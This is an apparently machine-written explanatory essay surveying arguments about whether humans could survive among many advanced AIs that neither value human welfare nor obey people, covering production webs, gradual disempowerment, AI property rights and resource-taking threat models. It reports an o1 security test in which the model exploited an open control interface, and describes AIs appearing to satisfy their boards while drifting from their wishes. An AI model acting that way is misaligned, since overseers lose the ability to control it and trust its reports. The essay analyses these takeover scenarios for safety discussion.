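# Whether humans could live alongside many advanced AIs that do not care about human welfare

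## What the question asks and what it assumes

A multi-agent AI order is a society or economy in which many separate AI systems hold most of the power and no single one rules. Writers on the risks of advanced AI disagree about what would happen to people in such an order if the AI systems neither valued human welfare nor took instructions from humans. Some expect people to lose their jobs, then their say in how the world runs, and then the land and food that keep them alive. Others expect the AI systems to trade with people, or at least to leave their property alone. No such order exists yet, so most of the arguments are theoretical, and they draw on economics, law and game theory as much as on computer science.

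Suppose that in a river valley, one AI system runs the power company, another runs the copper mine, and several more compete over the farms, the bank and the data centres. They sign contracts with one another, own land and shares, and go to court when a supplier fails to deliver. A retired schoolteacher lives in the valley. No school has hired a human for years, but she owns her house and some shares in the power company, and the dividends pay for her groceries. The system that runs the farm sells her bread because it can spend her money, but it would not change its plans if she starved or lower its prices if she told it to. Whether she can stay depends on what she can still afford when a system bids for the same electricity to run a data centre, and on what the other systems would do if one of them took her house.

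The legal side of this example follows a proposal by the writer Guive Assadi. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argued that AI systems should have the right to earn wages, refuse tasks, make contracts and own any property a human can, such as stocks, bonds and land. He had in mind systems whose desires persist from one context to the next, not current models like Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a similar kind of system, one at least as smart as a human and able to carry out complex plans over long periods. They make no claim about consciousness in their model. An AI "wants" something, as the word is used here, if it reliably acts to bring that thing about.

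### Caring and obeying

Two things could tie an AI's behaviour to the interests of people. It may value human welfare, giving people's wellbeing some weight for its own sake and not only as a means. Or it may follow instructions, doing what a human operator or owner asks whether or not it cares about anyone. An AI could easily do one without the other, though discussions of AI alignment often treat them as the same.

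Suppose the system that runs the copper mine cares nothing for people but obeys its owner. It closes a shaft when he tells it to and pays the profits into his account. The owner still has his power, and everyone else's prospects depend on how he and other owners use theirs, which is a familiar political problem. Now suppose the system values human welfare but ignores instructions. It might overrule people for their own good. People would have lost control of it, but they would probably still have enough to eat.

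The hard case removes both ties, which changes what ownership means. Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law an AI system belongs to whoever creates it, and courts and police enforce the owner's right to modify or delete it. That enforcement protects owners while humans, or machines that obey them, carry it out. Once disobedient AIs hold most of the power, a human may have valid title to a mine, a house or an AI system and still depend on the AIs having their own reason to respect it.

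The question assumes that no AI gives any weight to human welfare, which is a stronger assumption than some of the literature needs. Salib and Goldstein treat misalignment as a matter of degree. They write that if a system's goals overlapped with an AI company's by 40%, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped by 80%. Including every AI in the assumption matters because a minority that cared about people would have its own resources to spend on them, and the argument would then be about the size of that minority's share. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they might get a tenth of the universe by making a great many.

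An AI can give human welfare zero weight without being hostile to humans. A standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi observes that such a system could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to own the whole world and turn it into paperclips, but it would have to weigh that prize against the risk of a failed revolt. Its goal alone does not determine which option is better, so the question of whether humans could live alongside such AIs has no immediate answer. The question also has some practical interest, because nobody today knows how to make sure that AI systems pursue the goals humans want, and an arrangement that kept people safe among indifferent AIs would not require that knowledge.

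### What people could lose, and in what order

Exclusion is a process in which humans lose paid work, then influence, then property, and finally the means to live. Influence here means a say in decisions that shape the world, through votes, offices or control of companies. The stages are likely to happen in this order, but one can happen without the next.

Paid work can disappear while incomes rise. According to *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a world with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, rapid adoption, little regulation and strong protection of property. Wages there fall to about the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to stay alive. Capital earns all the income, so humans who own capital become very wealthy, while those who own none may have to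 rely on charity or redistribution. *Superintelligence 18*, a later part of the guide, says humans would do quite well if they held some investments, if nobody stole or manoeuvred away too much of their property, and if their population did not grow too fast. The schoolteacher in the valley is in roughly this position. But the forecast assumes strong protection of property, which is in doubt among AIs that neither care about humans nor obey them.

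People can also lose political influence but keep their property. Many countries bar foreign residents from voting in most elections, yet their courts enforce foreigners' contracts, and few governments tax foreigners so heavily that their property becomes worthless. Salib and Goldstein use this example to show that AIs could hold private-law rights (the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm) without political ones. The example applies equally well to humans who own property in a world that AIs govern. They argue that governments avoid extortionate taxes on foreigners because such taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them. The comparison therefore holds only to the extent that AIs would gain from dealing with humans.

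People can also lose the means to live without anyone taking their property. AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* imagines a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another and need nothing from outside. Its human workers leave with very generous retirement packages. Company boards and regulators then lose track of what the firms are doing, while goods remain cheap and plentiful. People eventually die because the companies have used up or ruined arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need and machines do not. Nobody in the story expropriates people, that is, takes their property by force or by changing the law without payment, but the retired workers cannot buy clean water with their retirement packages.

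In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks separately whether humans would lose theirs. In a growing economy, the first need not bring about the second. If total wealth rose a hundredfold and AIs owned 99% of it, humans would be exactly as rich as before. Their 1% share would buy them very little influence, but it could still keep them fed, provided that the AIs' demand had not driven up the prices of food, land and energy.

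### Why indifferent AIs might leave people alone

If the AIs neither care about humans nor obey them, any reason to spare humans has to come from the AIs' own interests. The literature contains three such reasons: the AIs need humans, they want rules for themselves that also happen to protect humans, or they would lose more than they gained by removing humans.

The most familiar of these is AIs' need for humans. AI systems depend on chips, power stations and mines, all of which humans currently build and maintain. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could stay useful long after AIs had become better at every task, because of comparative advantage: a party that is worse at everything can still profitably do the jobs for which it gives up less of other goods than the other party would. They picture humans looking after server farms while AIs use their computing power for more valuable work.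 They concede that private-law rights for AIs would do little good if this advantage ran out. AIs would stop needing humans altogether if they became what Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, call self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died.

Shared rules could protect people who are of no use to anyone. An AI with savings has an interest in living where nobody seizes savings. Assadi's core argument is that if a group of AIs took everything humans owned, each member would have to wonder whether it might be next. The argument does not require humans to work, or even to trade much, but it does assume that the AIs cannot easily settle on a different rule, such as one that protects only property owned by AIs.

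One argument for peace requires only that a war would be destructive, not that humans are useful or that the two sides share rules. Salib and Goldstein consider a war between humans and AIs that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, which is half of the 80% that survives, so both would prefer any peace that gives each of them more than 40%. Humans' prospects worsen as the AIs grow stronger. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from fighting and humans 8%, so the peace deals that suit both sides would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. If the AIs were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, no deal would be better for both sides than fighting. The destructiveness of war alone therefore protects people to the extent that they can still do damage, or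 that a war would do damage regardless of what they did.

### Some terms from game theory

Much of the argument about these reasons uses the vocabulary of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did harm. Salib and Goldstein think humans and AIs are heading for one under today's law. In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other. Each gets 3,000 units of value if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whether the other ignores it (5,000 rather than 3,000) or attacks (1,000 rather than nothing). Only the order of these numbers matters, and it rests on assumptions, chiefly that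 striking first brings an advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual attack is the only Nash equilibrium in the game just described, because a side that alone chose not to attack would drop from 1,000 to 0. Driving has two equilibria, everyone on the left and everyone on the right, because a driver who switched sides alone would collide with oncoming traffic.

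A focal point is a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no working phones, may both walk to the big clock because each guesses that the other will go there. Focal points matter most where a game has several equilibria and the parties need to settle on the same one. Assadi describes the security of property as a focal point, and Salib and Goldstein think that law can serve a similar function between humans and AIs.

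### One dominant AI or many

Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". They defend this by suggesting that the first human-level AI might crowd out investment in others, and that copies of it with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. They may be right, but the simplification omits the most interesting feature of a world with many separate AIs, which is that AIs with different goals may have as much to fear from one another as from people.

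The usual contrast between one ruling AI and many comes from Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. *Superintelligence* dealt mostly with that outcome and more briefly with "multipolar scenarios", which Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define as those where no single AI or agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17* notes that predicting what happens in these scenarios requires knowing how the agents would interact as well as what each of them wants.

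The number of AIs in a world does not show whether it is a singleton. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can contain many kinds of independent agents, as a democratic state does, and it could arise without a ruler if all advanced agents came to share the same values or enforce the same moral code. A million copies of one AI might amount to a single agent. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs, unlike evolved organisms, have no clear boundaries between individuals. Shared property rules alone would not make many AIs a singleton, though. Bostrom's moral code has to be detailed enough to steer all of world society towards common goals, and property law leaves each owner free to pursue its own.

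Whether there is one dominant AI or many affects the reasons for sparing people. A single dominant AI might still need humans for a time, or stand to lose a lot by fighting them. But it would not need rules that protect owners from one another because, as Assadi says, no other agents would be left to draw lessons if it took people's property.

Writers have taken four positions on how humans would fare alongside many AIs. Critch expects competition between automated firms to push humans out, regardless of which firms are involved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifferent AIs to take the resources that people live on, and think AIs could coordinate in new ways once they can guarantee to each other that they will keep a deal. Salib and Goldstein expect trade, backed by private-law rights for AIs, to make peace worth more than war to both sides. Assadi expects AIs to respect human property even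 when human work has become worthless. The four positions differ on whether many AIs would unite against humans, whether human work would still cover the subsistence cost (what a person must spend on food, shelter and energy to stay alive), when AI production could run without people, and how fast robots and factories could multiply.

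## The case that competition between automated firms pushes humans out

Critch argues that competition between automated firms could push humans out without any AI attacking anyone. In his account, software does the firms' work better than people can, and people find out too late what the firms are doing. He set out the argument in 2021 as a short story, told in several versions to show that the ending did not depend on the details.

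### From management software to an economy without people

In the first version of Critch's story, competing technology companies sell software that analyses a business's cash flow, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff by itself and settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including chief executives. A company that keeps its human managers makes decisions more slowly and closes fewer deals than its rivals, so it either automates or falls behind.

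The most automated companies then start trading with one another. They form a small economy that covers materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything from raw materials and electricity. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years, the production web is complete, and most of its companies employ no humans.

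Human oversight fails around this time. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their payments. The courts cannot help either, because antitrust law judges companies largely by whether they harm consumers, and these companies sell people many goods at very low prices.

By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy, so they make less and less for people, and nobody can stop them from using up the land, water and air that humans need.

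Other writers had imagined such an economy. Critch credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch added an explanation of why many different sequences of events might lead to such an economy.

### Why the order of events matters little

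Critch calls the competition in his story a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps, even if someone interferes with one of the agents. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people lead at different moments without changing the destination.

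In the second version of the story, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later, and the ending is the same. Suppose that software at the copper mine in the valley designs a new tunnel in an hour and a human manager takes a week to approve it. The manager is slowing the mine down, and a rival that replaces its manager will outcompete it. If software managed the mine and humans designed the tunnels, the designers would be slowing it down. Competition rewards a firm for automating whichever human step is slowest, until no human steps remain. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, such as a thermostat that brings a room back to the same temperature whichever window someone opens.

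Banks and governments do better in the third version. Some banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

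If this argument is right, making one AI safe or closing one company would achieve little, because another would take over its role. Critch still thinks it is worth giving individual AIs a strong preference against human extinction. He also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find ways for companies to interact more cooperatively.

The stories illustrate a possibility, and they all depend heavily on the assumption that a large part of the economy adopts the most efficient method available at every stage. One reader objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Either could delay the outcome, but would prevent it only if humans everywhere kept control of some industry that the production web could not do without.

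### Extinction with some people's consent

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (roughly, AIs that can do all the kinds of intellectual work people do) and die out as a result. He gave a further 50% to a slower process he calls industrial dehumanization, in which industries automate until together they can sustain an economy without humans, and pollution, exhausted resources or war then kill everyone. The total is 85% because, as he explained in the comments on the essay, the 50% covers only cases in which no earlier loss of control had already led to extinction. He expected humanity's fate in most of these slower cases to be settled between 2030 and 2040, and the last deaths to come between 2040 and 2050. These figures are a personal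 forecast that he did not derive from a model.

Critch's essay also gives a reason why people would let this happen. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, an attitude he calls successionism, and he expects these people to gain power as the economy automates. Obedient AI would not solve the problem, because it would obey them too. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he concludes that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. A reader commented that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. On that view, the difficulty is getting those opponents to agree that the danger is real and to agree on what to do about it.

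Critch's remedy is to protect industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. Another reader asked how humans could keep such protection in place if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch conceded that they could not, and said humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. His remedy therefore has to take effect before many disobedient AIs hold most of the power, because after that the human owners of these industries would have little to bargain with.

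### Institutions that needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to culture and government. They argue that societies have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human participation. Voters and shoppers influence institutions deliberately, but institutions also need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and cooperative citizens. This need has kept institutions tied to human interests, and it is easy to overlook because it has never disappeared. AI that did these jobs better would remove the need. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by AIs to seize power.

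People currently do most of the work and most of the buying. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output in the United States, and that labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms that want to grow therefore have to please people. If AI replaces their labour, people lose their main source of income and with it most of their influence over what firms make. This shift can accelerate, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which leaves people even less able to compete. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process, in which managers hand decisions to AI because refusing would put their firms at an immediate disadvantage, and then need more AI to keep up with the faster pace.

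Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making goods for customers who spend so little. Some things might stay cheap even then, so people could have endless AI-made entertainment but be unable to afford a house.

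Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas, customs and beliefs that compete to spread. So far, all of them have needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out when their communities lost ground to others, which put a rough limit on how harmful ideas could become. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, an ideology could flourish even if it was disastrous for people. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through published text, but it is weaker evidence about culture without people, because fascinated humans did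 much of the spreading and the harm was small.

States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers who know this have to be careful. Automated security forces would remove that check, and automated surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began. The best historical evidence that Kulveit and colleagues offer comes from "rentier states", countries whose governments get much of their income from oil or similar sources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Citizens there tend to take less part in politics, and governments use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. But many oil-rich governments still house, feed and subsidise their citizens, so this is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose the means to live. Those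 governments are also run by humans, who can fear a revolt and sympathise with their neighbours.

Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and profit more. Attempts to help can also shift the problem elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues consider a government that taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income, which makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that these losses begin in culture, because distorted values lead to bad politics, then to bad economic rules, and then to faster adoption of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points to an earlier stage, when people compete with teams of humans and AIs whose work may already reflect human values less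 well. If Critch is right about agent-agnostic processes, it matters little where the losses begin.

### What a firm does with its profits

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch in the discussion of the 2021 story. He agreed that competition pushes firms to automate, produce and invest, but argued that a firm that did exactly what its shareholders wanted would do the same. It would be fully automated, trade with the other automated firms and match their efficiency, and its human shareholders would still receive the proceeds. Competition therefore does not explain why people get none of what the firms produce. He added that if food and oxygen ran short, AIs that worked for people would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

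One possible answer is that firms that pay their owners must lose out to firms that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of her income, while one human owner reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If both earn the same return on their investments, the share falls by closer to a third. Either way, the owner ends up thousands of times richer than at the start.

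Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. Every board wishes all the others would keep their meetings, but they never agree to do so, and Critch sees this failure to bargain as the main danger. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. In his view, the scenario is dangerous precisely to the extent that the AIs are misaligned. Another participant pointed out that shareholders' control is already loose, since a company can raise its share price by doing things that poison its shareholders.

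Critch and Christiano were arguing about what researchers should work on, and Christiano may well have been right that obedient AIs would remove most of the danger. But his reply depends on firms that work for human owners, and the question here assumes there are none. The system that runs the valley's power company would automate and invest as both men expect, but it would pay the schoolteacher's dividends only if it had its own reason to. So if automated firms neither care about people nor obey them, competition still gives them no reason to share what they make with people who have nothing to offer. Christiano's point does change the explanation, though. People lose out in this case because the firms are indifferent to them, and competition makes this happen faster and with fewer exceptions.

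### Critics of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, applies a similar objection to the wider argument. People who own capital would keep collecting its income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. As long as humans had the money, they would decide which films and ideas sold. Most people might still lose their power, but a few humans would gain it. The author asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them when truthful AI advisers could warn them in time, and guesses that outcomes in which every human loses power despite obedient AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

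Nearly all of these defences rely on AIs that work for their owners and tell them the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that human wealth and formal power would protect people far less if nobody had solved alignment. Even if AIs were obedient, capital might protect people less than expected. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has compared today's owners to the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth.

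*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, is sceptical for a different reason. It questions whether humans were ever in control of their societies. It also observes that any single person has almost no bargaining power against everyone else acting together, yet people hardly ever unite to exploit one person. The post finds no real argument that AIs would collude against humans, and considers it unlikely that AIs in China and America would do so together. It expects lasting checks and balances.

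The comparison is a good argument against the fear that AIs would jointly rob people. It is much weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who describe each firm and government ceasing to rely on people for its own reasons, so that a person can lose her job and later her water supply without any collusion. The lone individual of today also has a protection that humans among AIs would lack, because his neighbours need the same air, food and water and look after them for their own sake.

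Two papers from 2026 narrow the claim further. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it matters less for this report's question, which assumes that advanced AIs already exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent loss of influence from extinction, since people might stay numerous and comfortable but never again have a real say in where civilisation goes. According to the paper, dependence on AI need not lead even to permanent loss of influence, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain it.

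### Must competition destroy what people need?

The step from losing influence to losing food, water and air is the least developed part of the case. Critch's stories cover it in a sentence or two. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for concrete examples of strong incentives to do things that harm humans, such as polluting far more or no longer growing food, and for some estimate of how strong those incentives would be.

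Suppose the copper mine can clean its waste water for 2% of its revenue, and only humans drink from the river. A mine that dumps its waste has slightly more to invest each year than one that cleans it. By Christiano's arithmetic, a handicap of this size would take a very long time to drive the cleaner mine out of business. An AI with some reason to spare the river could therefore clean its waste and survive. But an indifferent AI has no reason to spend even 2%, and it would dump its waste even if it had no competitors.

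Competition favours cheap and fast production, which sometimes involves ruining a river, but it does not have to favour firms that destroy human habitats. Critch himself cites research showing that competition has sometimes pushed standards up, or towards the middle, and that the direction is likely to vary between industries. The damage done by indifferent firms would depend heavily on how large the machine economy grew. In Critch's fastest story, factories that build more factories spread across the whole surface of the Earth, leaving little room for people even if every factory were clean.

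A law requiring every mine to clean its water would remove the competitive advantage of polluting. Human societies pass such laws partly because polluters and their neighbours share the same rivers. AIs would have similar reasons to forbid damage to one another, such as flooding a neighbour's mine or overloading a shared power grid. Those reasons would not apply to pollution that harms only humans. Each AI gains by dumping waste in the river and none is hurt when the others do, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have nothing to negotiate about.

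In Critch's fastest story, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories make an agreement of this limited kind. They want to avoid a conflict, so they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. The deal keeps the peace between them but does nothing for the people who live in the sectors. Order among AIs can exist without safety for humans, so an argument for coexistence has to explain why the first would lead to the second.

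One way to protect humans would be to give them rights under rules that the AIs want for themselves. If the AIs' courts enforced every owner's rights, a mine that poisoned a schoolteacher's well would have to pay her. The rules would also have to apply widely. In the third version of Critch's story, companies move to wherever the law is loosest, and strict countries relax their rules. Critch does not think this is inevitable. He notes that some agent-agnostic processes are good for people, and he supports Clark and Hadfield's proposal to use market-like competition to improve AI regulation. But competing regulators will supply the protections that powerful parties reward, and if those parties are AIs indifferent to humans, the protections might not include clean air for humans.

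Property law would protect houses and wells better than the atmosphere, which nobody owns. People with private-law rights could also sue over the air, but if thousands of firms were each using up a little of the oxygen, winning a case against one would barely affect how long the oxygen lasted.

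## The case that AIs indifferent to humans would take what humans live on

In Critch's stories, automated companies ruin the land and water while competing with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that even an AI with no rivals and no wish to harm anyone has a reason to take the resources people live on whenever it has another use for them.

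The argument rests on opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. If the system running the valley's power company could put solar panels on the schoolteacher's garden, leaving the garden alone would mean giving up some electricity. If the system gives her welfare no weight, nothing in its calculation makes up for even a small loss. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to the position of orangutans. Most people would like orangutans to thrive, but people still clear orangutans' forests for the land. Some people care enough about orangutans to pay for reserves, but an indifferent AI would not set aside even that much for humans.

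### A billionaire's small change

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky responds to the common objection that the solar system is so large that AIs could leave the Earth alone and hardly notice the difference. He imagines a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that surrounds the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. To keep daylight on Earth, it would have to leave a gap and give up 4.54 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not give up the light just because the amount is small, as Arnault does not send people $77.18 just because he can afford to.

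The figures are correct. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the Earth's radius, *R*, about 6,370 km. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, about 150 million km, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore π*R*² / 4π*d*², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This assumes that the gap follows the Earth around its orbit. A rigid shell just inside that orbit would need a gap all the way round, which would take up about one part in 23,000 of its area. The same share of Arnault's fortune is roughly $7 million.

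Yudkowsky's point does not depend on the exact price, because a low price is not a reason to buy. Arnault could afford a $77 cookie, but his wealth does not make him want one. Random generosity would not help either, because he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things at that price, and there are far more than three billion things he could pay for. The size of the solar system also matters little, because an AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive in a much smaller one. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

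Yudkowsky argues that people could not rely on trading their work for sunlight, just as Arnault will not pay $77 for a cookie he can get for less elsewhere. He accepts the principle of comparative advantage, but it assumes that both trading partners continue to exist. If AIs could use a patch of sunlight to make more of what they value than people could, they would gain more by taking it than by trading for what people made with it. Taking it would be less worthwhile if doing so were difficult or risky, for instance because other AIs would punish the theft.

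Yudkowsky says that the essay refutes only the claim that superintelligences will leave people alone because the solar system is large. The refutation is convincing, but AIs might still have some other reason to spare people.

### Why modest AIs might not be enough

The argument requires at least one AI that wants much more than a small solar farm, since even a thousand AIs that each wanted only that would leave plenty of sunlight. Yudkowsky expects there to be such an AI because the companies that build AIs would not be satisfied with modest ones. If an AI escaped and ran on a single solar panel without bothering anyone, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

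AIs with modest goals might also create AIs with ambitious ones. An AI that only wants a good enough result has no objection to building a tireless helper, since the helper will deliver that result too. And an AI with a hundred separate desires will always want more energy if extra energy always serves even one of them slightly better.

Yudkowsky cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as evidence that training produces persistence. The program the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface the testers had left open by mistake, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret file. This shows that a model trained on hard problems may find a way around obstacles its testers did not foresee. It is weak evidence that a model would seek unlimited energy, because o1 had nothing more to gain once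 it had the file.

In a world of many AIs, though, what a few of them want may matter more than what the average AI wants. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that if even some powerful AIs want rapid industrial growth, it will happen unless the AIs agree to limit it or the others fight to stop it.

### Three motives for harm

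MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's views, gives three reasons an indifferent AI might kill people. It could want the air, water, sunlight and other resources that people depend on. It could build industry whose waste and heat make the Earth unlivable. Or it could kill people because they might fight back or build a rival AI. Growth in the AIs' power would affect each reason differently.

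Stronger AIs should have less reason to fear humans. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replied in the comments that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely. If he is right, fear as a motive for killing people is most dangerous while AIs are still weak enough for people to threaten them. Greenblatt likewise thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill large numbers of people while taking power.

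The existence of many AIs also changes this motive. Each AI already has rivals, so one more built by humans would usually make little difference. But people could become targets because they were useful to a rival. An AI at war might destroy a town that supplied its enemy, even if the townspeople could not defend themselves.

The side effects of industry do not weaken in this way. Machines give off heat whether or not their owner fears anyone, and stronger AIs can build more machines. MIRI suggests that if self-replicating machines multiplied fast enough, their waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Christiano also finds it more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that a Dyson sphere would kill people.

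The AIs would also still have a motive to take Earth's resources as they expand into space, even though Earth becomes a smaller part of what they own. Soares notes that an indifferent AI can use both the Sun and the living things on Earth for energy, and that it will use the living things as long as they yield more energy than it spends collecting it. He recalled, without checking, that burning the living matter on a square metre of ground gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Burning all life on Earth would therefore provide about ten days' worth of sunlight, once. Christiano called the gain a rounding error. A gain that small is a good reason to expect an AI that cares slightly about people to leave living things alone, but an AI that does not care at all would still take the energy.

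### How little concern would be enough

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some horses survived the arrival of machines because they were still useful and others because people loved them. They conclude that humans would survive a superintelligence only if they remained useful to it or it cared about them in particular. This argument leaves out the possibility that AIs would spare people because of rules the AIs kept for their own sake.

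Christiano's main objection is that an AI might spare humans even if it cared about them only very slightly. He guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of this gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something more like a month than a year. People already spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, which is about $100, on protecting the environment, respecting gods they do not believe in and being considerate to strangers. Christiano sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it, and he knows of no convincing reason to be confident that it would not. He adds that a slight dislike of humans could likewise be enough for an AI to kill them, because the resources at stake are so small.

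Greenblatt put numbers on this argument in what he called "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would fail to protect them. Together, these figures give about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough to protect people. He also allowed a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which improves the odds a little.

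He estimated that industrial growth adds about 15 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the seizure of power about 5, and AIs that actively want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, about 4. He expected about 35% of people to die in the cases where humanity survives, which accounts for the rest of the deaths in his estimate.

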